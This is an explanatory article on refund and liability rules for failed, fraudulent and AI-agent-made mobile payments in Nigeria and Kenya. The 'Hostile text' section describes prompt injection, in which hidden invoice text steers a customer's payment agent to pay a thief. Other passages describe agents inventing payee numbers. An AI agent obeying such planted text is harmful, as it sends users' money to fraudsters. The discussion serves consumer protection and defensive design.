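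The Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) and the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), the telecoms regulator, have drafted much stricter rules for failed airtime and data purchases. An airtime purchase can pass through a bank, a reseller and a mobile network, and each may blame another when it fails. The draft *National Framework on Failed Airtime & Data Transactions* would have every company in the chain use the same codes for success and failure. A failure code would settle the matter between the network and the reseller, so the bank could refund the customer without waiting for them to agree.

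The refund would have to arrive within 30 seconds of a confirmed failure, without the customer asking for it. If the network doesn't respond at all, the reseller would retry for up to an hour. Any purchase still unclear after 24 hours would count as failed and be refunded. Under this rule, Ikenna would have had her ₦20,000 back the next day. Banks could retry a purchase no more than twice, which should reduce multiple debits for the same airtime.

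The rules would also let the network deduct airtime from a customer's balance if it had wrongly reported a failure and the customer had received both the airtime and a refund. Someone who sees airtime disappear after a refund should check whether this is the reason before complaining.

Airtime sent to a wrong but working number is treated more like a mistaken transfer. The network would need the recipient's consent before taking it back. If the recipient doesn't reply, the buyer would need an affidavit or notarised letter promising to cover any resulting loss. That will rarely be worth the trouble for a small top-up.

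Under the draft, customers could complain to either their bank or the network, but the five-working-day limit for taking unresolved disputes to the two regulators applies to disputes between companies and doesn't give customers a deadline. The CBN and NCC would track failures and refunds on a shared dashboard and could impose penalties, but the draft doesn't fix the amounts. Until the framework is in force, a customer with a failed purchase has to use the ordinary two-week complaint process.

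### Fraud that the customer approved

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the fraudster deceives the customer into sending the money. These losses are the hardest to recover because the customer used their own phone and PIN, so the payment looks correct in every record.

Two of the Nigerians in Anuforo's article lost money this way. Gozie Daf paid ₦130,000 to a seller who disappeared. Ogoma paid ₦340,000 for goods into an account supplied by a roadside payment operator, who then blocked her. She complained to the payment platform, which advised her to get a court order, but she didn't know how.

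Nigeria has drafted rules that would give victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud a way to get a refund. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Draft Guidelines for Handling Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2025) would apply to every institution the bank licenses, including mobile-money operators, and to every electronic channel. Their description of APP fraud covers both impersonation and a recipient who "wilfully refused to fulfil an obligation", so they should cover sellers who take the money and disappear.

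The guidelines still appear to be a draft. The Central Bank of Nigeria's magazine listed them in December 2025 as "Exposure Guidelines", meaning a text released for comment, and no final version seems to have followed. They would also exclude payments made before they take effect, unless an institution chose to refund them. Customers defrauded today can't rely on the guidelines, but can cite them as the central bank's view of good practice.

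### A ₦200,000 example

Suppose the draft were in force unchanged. At 10 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, Ngozi receives a WhatsApp message that appears to come from her regular supplier, giving a new account number. She sends ₦200,000 from her bank to a wallet at another company. On Wednesday, the real supplier asks where the payment is, and she reports the fraud at 10 a.m.

| Step | Time limit in the draft | Latest time for Ngozi |
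|---|---|---|
| She reports the fraud | 24 hours expected, 72 hours at most | Thursday 4 February, 10 a.m. |
| Her bank tells the wallet company | 30 minutes after her report | Wednesday 3 February, 10.30 a.m. |
| Her bank acknowledges the report and gives her a case number | 24 hours after her report | Thursday 4 February, 10 a.m. |
| The investigation ends and she hears the decision | 14 working days | Tuesday 23 February |
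| She receives any refund | 48 hours after the investigation ends, and 16 working days after her report | Thursday 25 February |

Her bank would have to start investigating immediately, and the two institutions would jointly work out what went wrong. The CBN could direct NIBSS to withhold settlement of the ₦200,000, even if the fraudster had already moved it to another institution. This power may be the most valuable in the draft, because it could preserve the money. It would work only if the reports went through quickly, and by Wednesday the fraudster would have had two days to act.

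If the wallet company had inadequate fraud detection and failed to flag or freeze the money, it would pay the full ₦200,000. If neither institution was at fault and Ngozi was eligible, each would pay ₦100,000. If they rejected her claim, they would have to give reasons, and she could go to the CBN. An institution that missed the investigation deadline without a good reason could also face a penalty.

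The institutions could refuse a claim reported after 72 hours unless the customer had a reasonable justification, such as illness or not having known about the fraud, or unless the institutions' own control failures or staff negligence had contributed.

### The condition that could empty the no-fault rule

Whether Ngozi is eligible depends on clause 8.1 of the draft, which lists four conditions:

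1. She authorised the payment under false pretences and had no cause to suspect fraud.
2. She reported it within 72 hours and cooperated with the investigation.
3. There is no evidence of negligence, collusion or criminal intent on her part.
4. The institution did not have proper systems for spotting fraud, warning customers or verifying payments, and such systems could have stopped this one.

The word "and" joins the last two conditions, so on an ordinary reading Ngozi has to meet all four. That conflicts with clause 8.0, which splits costs equally only when neither institution is at fault. In that case, she fails the fourth condition and isn't eligible. She would get either ₦200,000 or nothing, depending on which clause prevails.

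A few unusual cases might still satisfy both clauses, such as when a third institution further along the chain failed, or when an institution lacked a suitable check through no fault of its own. It seems unlikely that the CBN wrote the equal split for these cases.

A lawyer for Ngozi would argue that clause 8.1 describes customers who qualify without excluding everyone else, and that clause 8.0 begins by making victims eligible, subject to the outcome of the investigation. The CBN was also careless with the list in clause 8.2, where "and" again joins the three exclusions. Read strictly, that clause would let an institution refuse a refund only if the customer was fraudulent or negligent, reported late, and also made the payment before the guidelines took effect, which nobody can have intended. Still, a bank deciding whether to pay will prefer the strict reading of clause 8.1, and most customers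 won't have a lawyer to challenge it.

The fourth condition is also harder to prove. Under the third, a lack of evidence against Ngozi counts in her favour, but the fourth requires someone to establish that an institution failed. The institutions would be investigating themselves, and the evidence is in their own systems. The July 2026 rules would help her somewhat by setting a minimum standard, so a bank that hadn't switched on fraud monitoring would plainly have failed. But a bank that had bought a monitoring system could say it had met the standard, even if the system was bad at catching fraud.

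The simplest fix would be to delete the fourth condition. The draft already makes an institution with inadequate detection pay the whole loss, so fault would then affect only who pays, not whether Ngozi gets a refund.

Even with that change, a lot would depend on how institutions judge the customer's conduct. The draft defines negligence as failing to take the care a competent person ordinarily would. Ngozi's app showed her the name on the wallet before she typed her PIN. If it wasn't her supplier's name, the bank could argue that she had reason to suspect fraud. Ogoma's bank could argue that a competent person doesn't send ₦340,000 to a stranger's account. The draft asks for a "higher duty of care" towards vulnerable customers but gives no examples of negligence, and the final text would be much more useful with some.

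### Kenya's promised compensation rules

Kenya has no equivalent text. The CBK promised compensation guidelines by the end of 2026 as part of the Kenya National Financial Inclusion Strategy 2025–2028. It planned to write them with other financial regulators and the competition authority, according to Radio Generation. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a draft.

The plan is to create a structured compensation system for scam victims, which suggests that it would cover payments the customer approved. The plan doesn't specify who would pay, how much, how quickly, or how careless customers would be treated. Progress would be measured partly by a fall in unresolved complaints, which is a weak measure because a provider can resolve a complaint by rejecting it.

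A Kenyan's chance of getting money back currently depends on whether they approved the payment. If they didn't, courts can award substantial compensation. HapaKenya's *Safaricom & DTB ordered to pay Ksh. 4.4M* (2026) reports that the High Court in Machakos upheld an award of KSh4,418,601 to Mercy Wairimu Kariuki, a victim of SIM-swap fraud, in which criminals take over a phone number. Safaricom must pay 60% and Diamond Trust Bank 40% because both breached their duty of care. Someone whom a fraudster persuaded to pay can't easily rely on that ruling. Their best argument is that the provider failed to act after they reported the fraud, as in the Family Bank case.

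Kenya's High Court has allowed a fraud victim's constitutional case against the CBK, Safaricom and M-Pesa to proceed, according to Glenbrook's *The Courtroom Test for M-PESA*. The court rejected the argument that the dispute belonged before regulators, which is unusual because Kenyan judges often send claimants back to them. The claim is about weaknesses in the mobile-money system as a whole, and the proposals include mandatory fraud reporting and court-supervised reforms. The court has decided only that it will hear the case, so other victims should still go to the provider and the CBK first.

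### Would compulsory refunds make customers careless?

Critics of compulsory refunds usually argue that people take less care with money that someone else will replace, and that providers would then pass the cost on to careful customers through higher fees. KCB argued similarly that Kiburi should bear the loss because he made the mistake.

The argument that refunds make customers careless has some merit, but probably less than providers suggest. Ngozi would still have a strong reason to be careful, because she would be without her ₦200,000 for more than three weeks and couldn't be sure of getting it back. Most victims also believe they are paying a supplier or a relative, not taking a risk, and knowing about a refund scheme wouldn't change that belief.

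Reported fraud losses in Nigeria in 2025 were about ₦2 in every ₦100,000 of electronic payments, and APP fraud is only part of that. Even if refunds made customers so careless that losses tripled, refunding every loss would cost about ₦6 per ₦100,000. The true rate for ordinary customers is certainly higher, because the total includes large business payments and some institutions report no fraud, but it would have to be many times higher before refunds threatened the system.

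Staged fraud is a more serious worry. Two friends could stage a scam, split the ₦200,000 and claim it back from the banks. The draft excludes claims involving collusion, but 14 working days may not be long enough to prove it. The fourth condition would block some of these claims, which may be why the CBN included it. But it would also deny refunds to honest victims whose banks had done nothing wrong, so a limit on repeat claims would be better targeted.

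The best argument for refunds is that they give institutions a reason to prevent fraud. A receiving institution that opens an account for a fraudster currently loses little when stolen money passes through the account, although it is often best placed to notice a new account that receives large sums from strangers and empties within minutes. Under the equal split, it would lose half of every such payment. But the fourth condition would let it avoid that loss by showing that it had the required software, whether or not the software worked.

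Britain made refunds compulsory in October 2024. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally and can deduct up to £100 from a claim. They can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, which is much harder to prove than the ordinary negligence in the Nigerian draft. Nigeria and Kenya could adopt the gross negligence test unchanged. A fixed deduction would suit them less well, because many losses are small and it could leave customers with no refund at all. A deduction of a few per cent would still give customers a reason to be careful.

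## When the customer's own AI agent made the payment

The rules on wrong and fraudulent transfers assume that a person typed the number or believed the fraudster. That assumption fails if a customer asks an AI agent to pay the electricity bill and the agent uses the right credentials to pay a stranger instead. Neither Kenya nor Nigeria appears to have a rule in force for this, so customers must rely on general rules about authorisation, contracts and electronic messages.

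### How the agent reached the money

The method of access determines what the provider's records show and whether the customer broke the provider's terms.

The safest arrangement leaves approval of the payment to the customer. On M-Pesa, a shop's website can send a payment request to the customer's phone that shows the business and the amount and asks for the PIN. An agent can fill the basket and trigger the request, but the customer approves it, so a dispute is like any other over an approved payment.

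An AI agent with a customer's card details can pay on any website that accepts the card, unless the bank asks for a one-time code. M-Pesa GlobalPay gives customers a virtual Visa card that draws on their wallet, and Nigerian banks issue cards that work online. If the goods never arrive or the shop charges the wrong amount, the customer's bank can reclaim the money through the card network, a process called a chargeback. A chargeback is unlikely to succeed if the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

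Giving the agent a wallet PIN or banking password is the riskiest choice. M-Pesa's terms require customers to keep the PIN secret and hold them responsible for payments made with it, and Nigerian banks' terms are similar. Providers wrote these clauses with relatives and thieves in mind, but typing a PIN into most agents also discloses it to another company, because they run on their maker's servers. An agent that runs entirely on the customer's phone doesn't disclose the PIN to anyone, but a provider may not accept that argument.

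With a connected account, the provider gives the agent limited access with the customer's consent, and the customer never shares a PIN. The provider has a record of the limits, so the customer has a strong claim if the provider allows a payment that exceeds them. According to the legal guide *Fintech 2026* (Ndolo, Wagacha and colleagues, 2026), Kenya has no specific rules for these connections, so they depend on private contracts. In Nigeria, the CBN's 2023 open-banking guidelines provide for a registry of approved companies, and customers should check whether the company behind an agent is on it.

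As of early December 2026, no licensed provider in either country appears to offer ordinary customers an agent that pays from their wallet without their approval each time. Xara, a Nigerian assistant launched in 2025, comes fairly close by making transfers that customers describe in WhatsApp messages. International AI assistants that can use a browser also work in both countries, wherever the customer's card or login works.

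The terms set by the makers of AI agents leave most of any loss with the customer. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A customer on the free service who lost KSh50,000 could recover only about KSh13,000, even after proving that the agent was at fault, unless a court set the cap aside. The law firm Bowmans describes a Kenyan bill that would require contract terms to be fair and reasonable in the circumstances known when the parties signed. The bill was still awaiting its first reading in the National Assembly, so customers can't rely on it.

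### Whose act is it?

Software isn't a legal person, so a customer can't sue it and it can't hold authority as an employee does. The law assigns its acts to a person, a step called attribution. Attribution doesn't settle who bears the loss. For instance, a victim of authorised push payment (APP) fraud made the payment but can still get the money back under a refund rule.

Kenya's rule is in Part VIA of the Kenya Information and Communications Act, which draws on a 1996 United Nations model law on electronic commerce. It attributes an electronic message to the person who sent it, the person who authorised someone else to send it, or the person on whose behalf someone programmed a system to send it automatically.

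An AI agent fits the last category less clearly than a standing order does, because its maker programmed it for millions of users and nobody wrote the particular payment into the code. A customer could therefore argue that the system was not programmed on their behalf. A Kenyan court would probably disagree, because the customer chose the agent, gave it the task and would have kept the benefit if it had worked.

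Nigeria has long lacked a general statute on electronic transactions. The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would supply one, and an adviser should check whether it has become law. Section 17 of the Cybercrimes Act of 2015, which is in force, makes electronic signatures binding and requires anyone who denies that a signature is theirs to prove it. Otherwise, Nigerian courts apply ordinary contract and agency law, under which someone who makes another party appear authorised usually can't later deny that authority if others relied on it.

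The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) deals with the problem more directly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law body, wrote it for countries to copy into their own statutes. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change this.

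The model law also bars the other side from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A shop that receives an order for 300 pairs of school shoes from one family's agent should probably ask before sending them. A wallet provider that sees a correct PIN and an ordinary amount has no such warning, so the exception would seldom help a customer against the provider.

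Neither Kenya nor Nigeria appears to have enacted this model law, so it has no force there. A lawyer could still cite it as a considered international view, but it mostly favours providers.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the best-known court decision on a machine's mistake, supports the same conclusion. Trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that the reversal was a breach of contract, because the programmer had not known when writing the software that anyone would trade by mistake. Kenyan and Nigerian courts may find this persuasive but don't have to follow it. The trial judge also stressed that the software did only what it was programmed to do, which is not true of an AI agent.

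If the customer brings a claim against the provider, a court will usually treat the agent's payment as the customer's own. The customer's chances depend on what went wrong and on how the provider behaved after hearing about it.

### An unclear instruction

Suppose Otieno, who lives in Kisumu, tells his agent, "Send Kamau 2,000 for the two weeks." He means KSh2,000 in total, but the agent sends KSh2,000 for each week, or KSh4,000, from his M-Pesa wallet.

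Otieno authorised a payment to Kamau, but not for this amount. Regulation 28(5), the Kenyan rule on payments made without the customer's knowledge, doesn't address a customer who knew about a payment but not its amount. Even if Otieno showed that the rule covered him, Safaricom could rely on the exclusion for instructions that appear to be the customer's own, because the agent used his credentials.

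His best route is therefore to ask Kamau for the extra KSh2,000, which Kamau has no right to keep, and to request a reversal if Kamau refuses. A claim against the agent's maker would be weak because the instruction had two reasonable readings. He would still have some case, because an agent that picks the larger sum without asking which reading he meant is badly designed.

### An invented or confused payee

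Now suppose Otieno asks the agent to pay a school, and the agent can't find the PayBill number, so it fills in a plausible one that belongs to another business. Language models sometimes invent details like this. An agent can also pick the wrong person when two contacts have the same name.

This time the payment was outside what Otieno asked for, so he has a much better claim against the agent's maker. That doesn't help him much with Safaricom, because Safaricom's records look the same as if he had mistyped the number. He should treat the transfer as a wrong-number payment and report it within minutes.

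Safaricom might object that Otieno gave up a safeguard by using an agent, because an agent may not compare the name on the payment screen with the intended payee. KCB made a similar argument against Kiburi, the advocate who entered a wrong PayBill number, but it failed in the High Court. The court based its ruling on what the bank did after Kiburi reported the mistake, so the ruling should apply whoever entered the number. Otieno's case would be the first to test this with an agent.

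Kenya's draft consumer protection framework would help the customer less than it appears to. As Mburugu explains, it would require providers to help reverse mistaken payments and to prove that they carried out payments correctly. But Safaricom did carry out the instruction correctly, and the fault was in the instruction.

Otieno can lose his best chance of getting the money back if he doesn't notice the payment quickly. People who make a payment themselves usually read the confirmation text, but a customer who has left the task to an agent may not look until evening, and an agent with access to his messages might archive the text as dealt with. Customers should have payment alerts sent to a phone or inbox that the agent can't control.

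### Hostile text

An agent receives its user's instructions and web pages as one stream of words, and it can't always tell which words to obey. A thief can therefore hide an instruction in a page, an invoice or a message, for example in white letters on a white background. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its defences had cut the success rate of such attacks on its browser agent to about 1%, which it still considered a meaningful risk. At that rate, if 10,000 agents read a thief's page, about 100 would send the thief a payment.

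Suppose that Otieno's agent opens a supplier's invoice for KSh6,000. Hidden text in it says that the Till number has changed, and the agent pays a thief. Otieno could claim that he never authorised the payment, but the provider can reply that his agent did, using credentials he supplied. He could instead claim that he is a fraud victim, but the provider can reply that nobody deceived him, because he never saw the invoice.

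If the provider treats the agent's payment as Otieno's, it should also have to treat him as deceived about the Till number, because the agent was. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the payment should count as his. No court in either country appears to have ruled on this argument, but it is probably the best one available to a customer in his position.

Nigeria's draft guidelines on APP fraud, which aren't in force, don't mention software. They could fairly easily be read to cover payments made by a deceived AI agent, since the thief still lied to get the customer's money. The customer would find it harder to meet the condition on negligence. A bank could argue that a competent person doesn't let software pay strangers, though this will become less convincing as more people do it. In Kenya, one sentence on AI agents in the promised compensation rules would settle whether these payments are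 covered.

A customer who writes "I sent it to the wrong Till" concedes having made the payment. An accurate complaint would read: "I told the software to pay my supplier. It paid someone else. I did not choose or see that payee." It should also ask the provider to treat the payment as unauthorised or, failing that, as fraud. Customers shouldn't hide the agent, since the log-in records may reveal it and make an honest claim look false. If a Kenyan provider accuses the customer of fraud in court, it has to meet a higher standard of proof than in an ordinary civil case, as Ndolo and colleagues explain.

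### What a signed mandate proves

Many of these disputes depend on what the customer told the agent. The agent's activity log is weak evidence of this because the agent's maker controls it. Payment companies have begun to replace these logs with signed mandates, short digital records of what the customer allowed.

In September 2025, Google published one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on digital signatures. The customer's phone holds a secret key and uses it to sign a record after the customer provides a fingerprint or PIN. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the record makes the check fail.

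Suppose that Achieng wants school shoes for her son and won't be at her phone when the agent buys them.

1. On Monday 7 December 2026 she describes what she wants. The agent drafts an intent mandate: one pair of black school shoes, size 36, for no more than KSh3,500 including delivery, by 6 p.m. on Friday. She reads it, and her phone signs it.
2. On Wednesday the agent finds a pair. The shop produces a cart record listing the shoes, a price of KSh3,200 and KSh200 for delivery. The shop signs this, which commits it to the goods and the total of KSh3,400.
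3. The agent compares the two records. The total is KSh100 under the limit, so it goes ahead.
4. A separate payment mandate goes to the card network and the card's issuer, telling them that an agent was involved.

If Achieng were present at the purchase, she would sign the shop's actual cart, leaving less to argue about later. The table shows how the records would bear on four possible disputes.

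| What went wrong | What the signed records show | Who has the stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charges KSh3,900 | Her limit was KSh3,500 and the shop's own total was KSh3,400 | Achieng, against the shop and the card issuer |
| Size 39 arrives | She signed for 36, and the shop signed for 39 | Achieng against the agent's maker; the shop sent what the agent ordered |
| The agent wrote 39 in the mandate, and she signed without reading it | Both records have 39 | The shop and the maker |
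| A fake shop takes KSh3,400 and sends nothing | Every record matches | Achieng, through a chargeback for goods not received |

As the fake shop shows, a signature proves that a particular key signed a particular text, but not that the signer is honest. Hostile text could still steer the agent to a thief whose cart fits the mandate, although the thief couldn't take more than KSh3,500. The signature also doesn't prove that Achieng was holding the phone. In Nigeria, she would have to prove under section 17 that she wasn't, so a careless signature could leave her worse off than having no mandate.

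Other systems provide weaker evidence of what the customer approved. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, the agent signs its requests to a shop. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't record what the customer wanted. The first version of Google's protocol covered cards, with bank transfers and wallets planned for later. Safaricom doesn't appear to accept signed mandates for ordinary wallet payments, where the PIN is still the record of approval. Customers can create a rough substitute for a signed mandate by putting the payee, the limit and the deadline in one written message to the agent and keeping a copy.

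### Kenya's draft National Payment System Bill

The draft National Payment System Bill could require a licence for payments made by AI agents. It would create a category called payment initiation service providers, which could make payments for customers without holding their money, according to Techweez's *CBK Proposes New Payment Bill for Banks and M-PESA* (2026). An agent that pays from a customer's wallet closely fits that description, so its maker would need a licence or have to work through a licensed company.

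Under the bill, the CBK "may require" providers to share data with the customer's consent, and separate regulations would later set the conditions and cost, so agents wouldn't automatically get access to every wallet. *Kenya's new payments bill could force banks to share customer data* (Abuya, 2026) likewise describes a CBK power to require sharing with licensed third parties. For a customer who uses an agent, the main benefit would be having a supervised company to complain to.

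Much would then depend on who has to refund the customer first. Under the European Union's 2015 payment services directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if a payment initiation company was involved. The customer deals only with the bank, which then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault.

A similar rule would suit Kenya because initiation companies may be small. allAfrica reports that the draft bill would require KSh250 million in capital from e-money issuers such as M-Pesa but only KSh10 million from payment gateways. A customer could win a claim against a company with little capital and still get nothing. Anyone advising on the bill should check whether its liability clauses say who must refund the customer first, require insurance, and define "authorised" in a way that covers a payment outside the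 customer's instructions. The National Treasury has published the draft alongside its public notices.

The current Act may already cover some companies that make AI agents. Its definition of a payment service provider, in the text published by Kenya Law, includes anyone who processes or stores data on behalf of users of payment services. Read literally, that includes a company whose agent handles a customer's payment details. The company would then need the CBK's authorisation and would have to provide a complaints process for customers. That reading would also cover an accountant who keeps a client's M-Pesa statements, so a court would probably interpret the definition more narrowly. The argument is still worth making in a complaint to the CBK, which can ask a company questions that a customer can't.

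### Who should bear the loss?

Customers can't inspect an AI agent or test it against attacks, so a rule that leaves the loss with them puts it on the people least able to prevent it, except where their own instruction was unclear. The rule does have some sense behind it, because customers choose the agent, word the instruction and set the limits, and only they know what they meant. If they were refunded, they could also easily stage a claim by planting hostile text on a page and sending the agent there.

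Providers are better placed to pay. They can hold a suspicious payment, they have a licence to lose, and customers already complain to them. The cost could be small. If, hypothetically, one agent payment in 1,000 went wrong and the average loss was KSh3,000, refunding every loss would cost KSh3 per agent payment. Nobody seems to have published real figures for either country. The objection is that providers would be paying for the mistakes of software they didn't choose and may not recognise, and the easiest way to avoid the cost would be to block every agent.

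The agent's maker can do the most to prevent errors. It sees failures across all its users and can fix them for everyone at once. It can make the agent ask the customer when an instruction is unclear and refuse to pay a new payee without approval. But many makers have no office in Kenya or Nigeria, which makes suing them slow and expensive. Some customers run free, openly published models on their own computers, and then there may be no company to pursue.

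A sensible rule would probably require the provider to refund any payment that went outside the customer's recorded instruction, less a small percentage, and allow it to recover the money from the agent's maker. Customers would bear the loss if their instruction was truly ambiguous, or if they gave the agent their PIN when the provider offered a safer connection. If the provider offered no such connection, it would be unfair to hold customers responsible for sharing a PIN, because they would have no approved way to use an agent.

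Such a rule needs a record that both sides trust, so signed mandates or something similar would have to come first. Without that record, a provider can't tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind.

### Nigeria's warning to banks

Nigerian officials have so far focused on limiting agents' access. At a cybersecurity conference on 18 November 2026, Rakiya Yusuf, the CBN's director of payments supervision, said that AI should "never be given more access, authority, or autonomy" than institutions can safely manage. She also called for tighter identity and access controls, human oversight and resilience testing. EconoTimes took these remarks from a BusinessDay report and notes that nobody has checked them against a CBN transcript or recording.

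Her remarks are non-binding advice. They concern the AI that banks themselves deploy, not an agent that a customer brings, though a bank could cite them as a reason to refuse such agents. A customer can also cite them to support a claim that a bank was careless, because a bank that knowingly connected an agent to an account without limits or identity checks ignored its supervisor's advice. Ujah (2026), in *Nigeria*, reported that Yusuf had already warned in September that a weakness in one technology vendor could spread across connected institutions.

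The CBN has reason to keep fraud controls tight. Digital payment fraud losses roughly halved in 2025, from ₦52.26 billion the year before, according to EconoTimes, and the CBN credits better monitoring, tighter controls and the linking of bank and national identity numbers. But a fraud model can easily mistake an agent for a thief when the agent pays a stranger at three in the morning from an unfamiliar device. If a bank relaxes its checks for agents, some thieves will get through, but if it doesn't, customers who use agents will probably have their accounts frozen more often.

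## Getting a frozen account released

A freeze stops customers from spending money they still own. The provider may have held one payment, blocked all outgoing money (called "post no debit" in Nigeria) or shut the whole wallet. Phone staff often can't explain the freeze because software imposed it. The customer's next step depends on who requested the block and whether a court approved it.

### How software places a hold

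When a fraud model scores a payment above the provider's threshold, the software raises an alert and takes the action the provider has configured, such as asking for extra proof of identity, holding the payment or blocking the account.

The alert then joins a queue. An analyst should review the payment and the customer's history, then release the money, investigate further or report the customer to the authorities. The hold takes effect within a second, but the release can take days. If the provider has set no expiry and nobody reviews the alert, the hold stays in place.

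Most customers in that queue are honest. Suppose a provider processes 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If its system catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments, it blocks 950 fraudulent payments and 49,995 honest ones. On these figures, a blocked payment has only about a one in 54 chance of being fraudulent, even though the provider can truthfully tell the customer that its system catches 95% of frauds.

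Raising the threshold reduces the number of honest payments wrongly flagged but lets more fraud through. Suppose that at a higher setting the same system catches 60% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.05% of honest payments.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 950 | 600 |
| Honest payments stopped | 49,995 | about 5,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.9% | 10.7% |
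| Staff time at ten minutes per alarm | about 8,500 hours | about 930 hours |

The lower threshold stops 350 more frauds but holds about 129 more honest payments for each extra fraud stopped. That is probably worthwhile if a hold lasts ten minutes, but much harder to defend if it lasts two weeks and the money was for rent. The lower threshold also creates nine times as much review work, which makes long holds more likely.

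Providers also have a legal reason to block accounts quickly. Ronald Kafwa lost his phone in October 2021 and called Safaricom to block his M-Pesa account, which held KSh751,680. Safaricom did not block it immediately, and the High Court ordered it to pay him KSh452,868, according to Afriwise's *A Win for Consumers*. A provider that blocks an account too late can owe the whole loss, but few customers will sue over a wrongful three-day hold.

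### What Nigeria's Baseline Standards require

The Central Bank of Nigeria's (CBN) *Issuance of Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solution* (2026) sets detailed rules for these systems. The Standards date from 10 March 2026 and apply to every institution the CBN supervises, including mobile-money operators. They are in force, but full compliance is not due until 10 September 2027 for commercial banks and 10 March 2028 for other institutions, according to the law firm Templars' *Automated AML Solutions in Nigeria* (2026). Until then, a customer can cite the Standards as what the CBN expects, but a provider can answer that it is still working towards them.

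Under the Standards, a provider's automated system must be able, "where justified by risk", to require more verification or place a temporary hold on a transaction pending review. The provider must write down its procedures for these interventions and keep them proportionate and consistent with customers' rights.

If AI raised the alert, the system must show the reviewer the key factors behind it, such as a payment that is unusual for similar customers. The reviewer must also see the customer's identity data, risk score, recent activity and previous alerts. These records should exist for each alert, so a customer can ask for their own in a data request.

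Providers must have their AI models independently validated at least once a year and after any significant change. The validation covers accuracy, fairness and bias, but only "where relevant and appropriate" to the provider's risk profile. A provider's own staff can do the validation if they had no part in building or running the model. A bank could therefore comply without any outsider checking whether its model flags, say, rural women more often than other customers.

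The provider must also set a maximum time for reviewing high-risk alerts, and senior management must approve it. The CBN does not specify a limit, so a provider could choose ten days. Because the duty covers only high-risk alerts, someone whose payment looked mildly odd might wait longer than someone whose payment looked highly suspicious.

Showing a reviewer the key factors doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because the usual tools for explaining complex models only approximate the factors a model used (Onyiah, 2026, *Ten risks in Nigeria's new AML rules*). Onyiah proposes a test in which a senior compliance officer tries to explain a live alert to an examiner or to a customer who disputes it. If the officer consistently can't, the provider shouldn't use the model for that kind of decision. The CBN doesn't require this test, but it is worth asking in a complaint whether an officer can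 explain the alert.

### Closing an alert is harder than holding a payment

The Standards restrict software much more tightly when it clears a customer than when it stops one.

| | Software closes an alert | Software holds a payment |
|---|---|---|
| When it may act | Only if a committee approved the rule, the decision uses both payment and identity data, the customer's risk rating is low and unchanged, and no other alert is open | Where justified by risk, pending review |
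| Notice to the CBN | The provider must report the practice, the types of alert and the share it may close | No specific duty |
| Too many in one quarter | The provider must tell the CBN | No equivalent |
| Checks for mistakes | Tests on past cases and a yearly internal audit | General limits on false alarms and yearly validation of AI models |

Providers need a committee or similar body to oversee all automated actions, including holds, and the Standards provide for automatic blocking under sanctions lists only after a confirmed match. But no rule requires a provider to track how many honest customers' accounts it put on hold, or for how long.

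The CBN had an understandable reason for the difference. The Standards exist to catch money laundering, and an alert that software wrongly closes may never be looked at again, while a person is supposed to review a hold. But this justifies the difference only if the review comes quickly, and the rules on closing alerts slow it down. Software can't clear a customer who already has another alert open, so one false alarm makes the next one take longer to fix.

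Providers could also report to the CBN each quarter how many payments they held, how long they typically held them and what share they released without finding anything wrong. This short addition would correct most of the imbalance, and providers' systems already have to log all of this data.

### The two circulars of 12 March 2026

The Central Bank of Nigeria's instant-payment circular, in force since 1 July, also requires fraud monitoring to help institutions restrict suspicious transactions. Afriwise describes this as monitoring in real time. The circular uses that phrase only for identity checks on accounts that customers open or reactivate online, but providers will have to act at once anyway, because a restriction is of little use once the money has gone.

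Customers can easily mistake the circular's one-device rule and its ₦20,000 first-day limit for a freeze. On a new account, the limit also applies to incoming money, so a first salary payment could fail. A couple who use one account from two phones may trigger the limit each time they switch. It makes sense for anyone who has just changed phones to wait a day before complaining.

A second circular of the same date, the Central Bank of Nigeria's *Addendum to the Revised Regulatory Framework for Bank Verification Number Operations* (2026), has been in force since 1 May. It introduced a temporary watch-list for bank verification numbers (BVNs) linked to suspected fraud. A BVN can stay on the list for at most 24 hours, during which the institution must contact the BVN's owner to ask about the transaction, according to Nairametrics' *CBN tightens BVN rules, introduces fraud watchlist for banking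 customers* (2026).

The 24-hour limit is the only fixed time limit in the CBN's 2026 rules on suspicious payments, and customers should quote it. However, it covers only time on the list. If a bank has also placed post no debit on the account under its own terms, it will probably argue that the limit doesn't apply to that restriction. An up-to-date phone number matters too, because the same circular allows only one change to the number linked to a BVN. If the bank calls an old number, the customer loses the chance to clear the matter up in a day.

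### When a Nigerian freeze needs a court order

Nigeria's Court of Appeal set the basic rule in *Guaranty Trust Bank v Adedamola* (2019). The Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), the country's financial crime agency, had no court order when it told the bank to restrict a customer's account. The court ruled that the EFCC needed one, and that the bank had to confirm that there was an order before acting.

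The court confirmed this in 2021, according to LawPavilion's *Guaranty Trust Bank PLC v. Odeyemi Oluyinka Joshua*. The same bank had frozen Joshua's account and deactivated his card because of an EFCC letter, and argued that it had no duty to check whether the EFCC had followed the law. The court held that a bank that doesn't ask about an order acts "at its peril", and upheld the damages against the bank. Savannah & Chemical Industries, a trading firm, won ₦3.6 million in damages and costs against the EFCC and the same bank over another illegal freeze, according to Onyekwere and Ohu's *Appeal court awards damages against EFCC, bank over illegal account freezing*.

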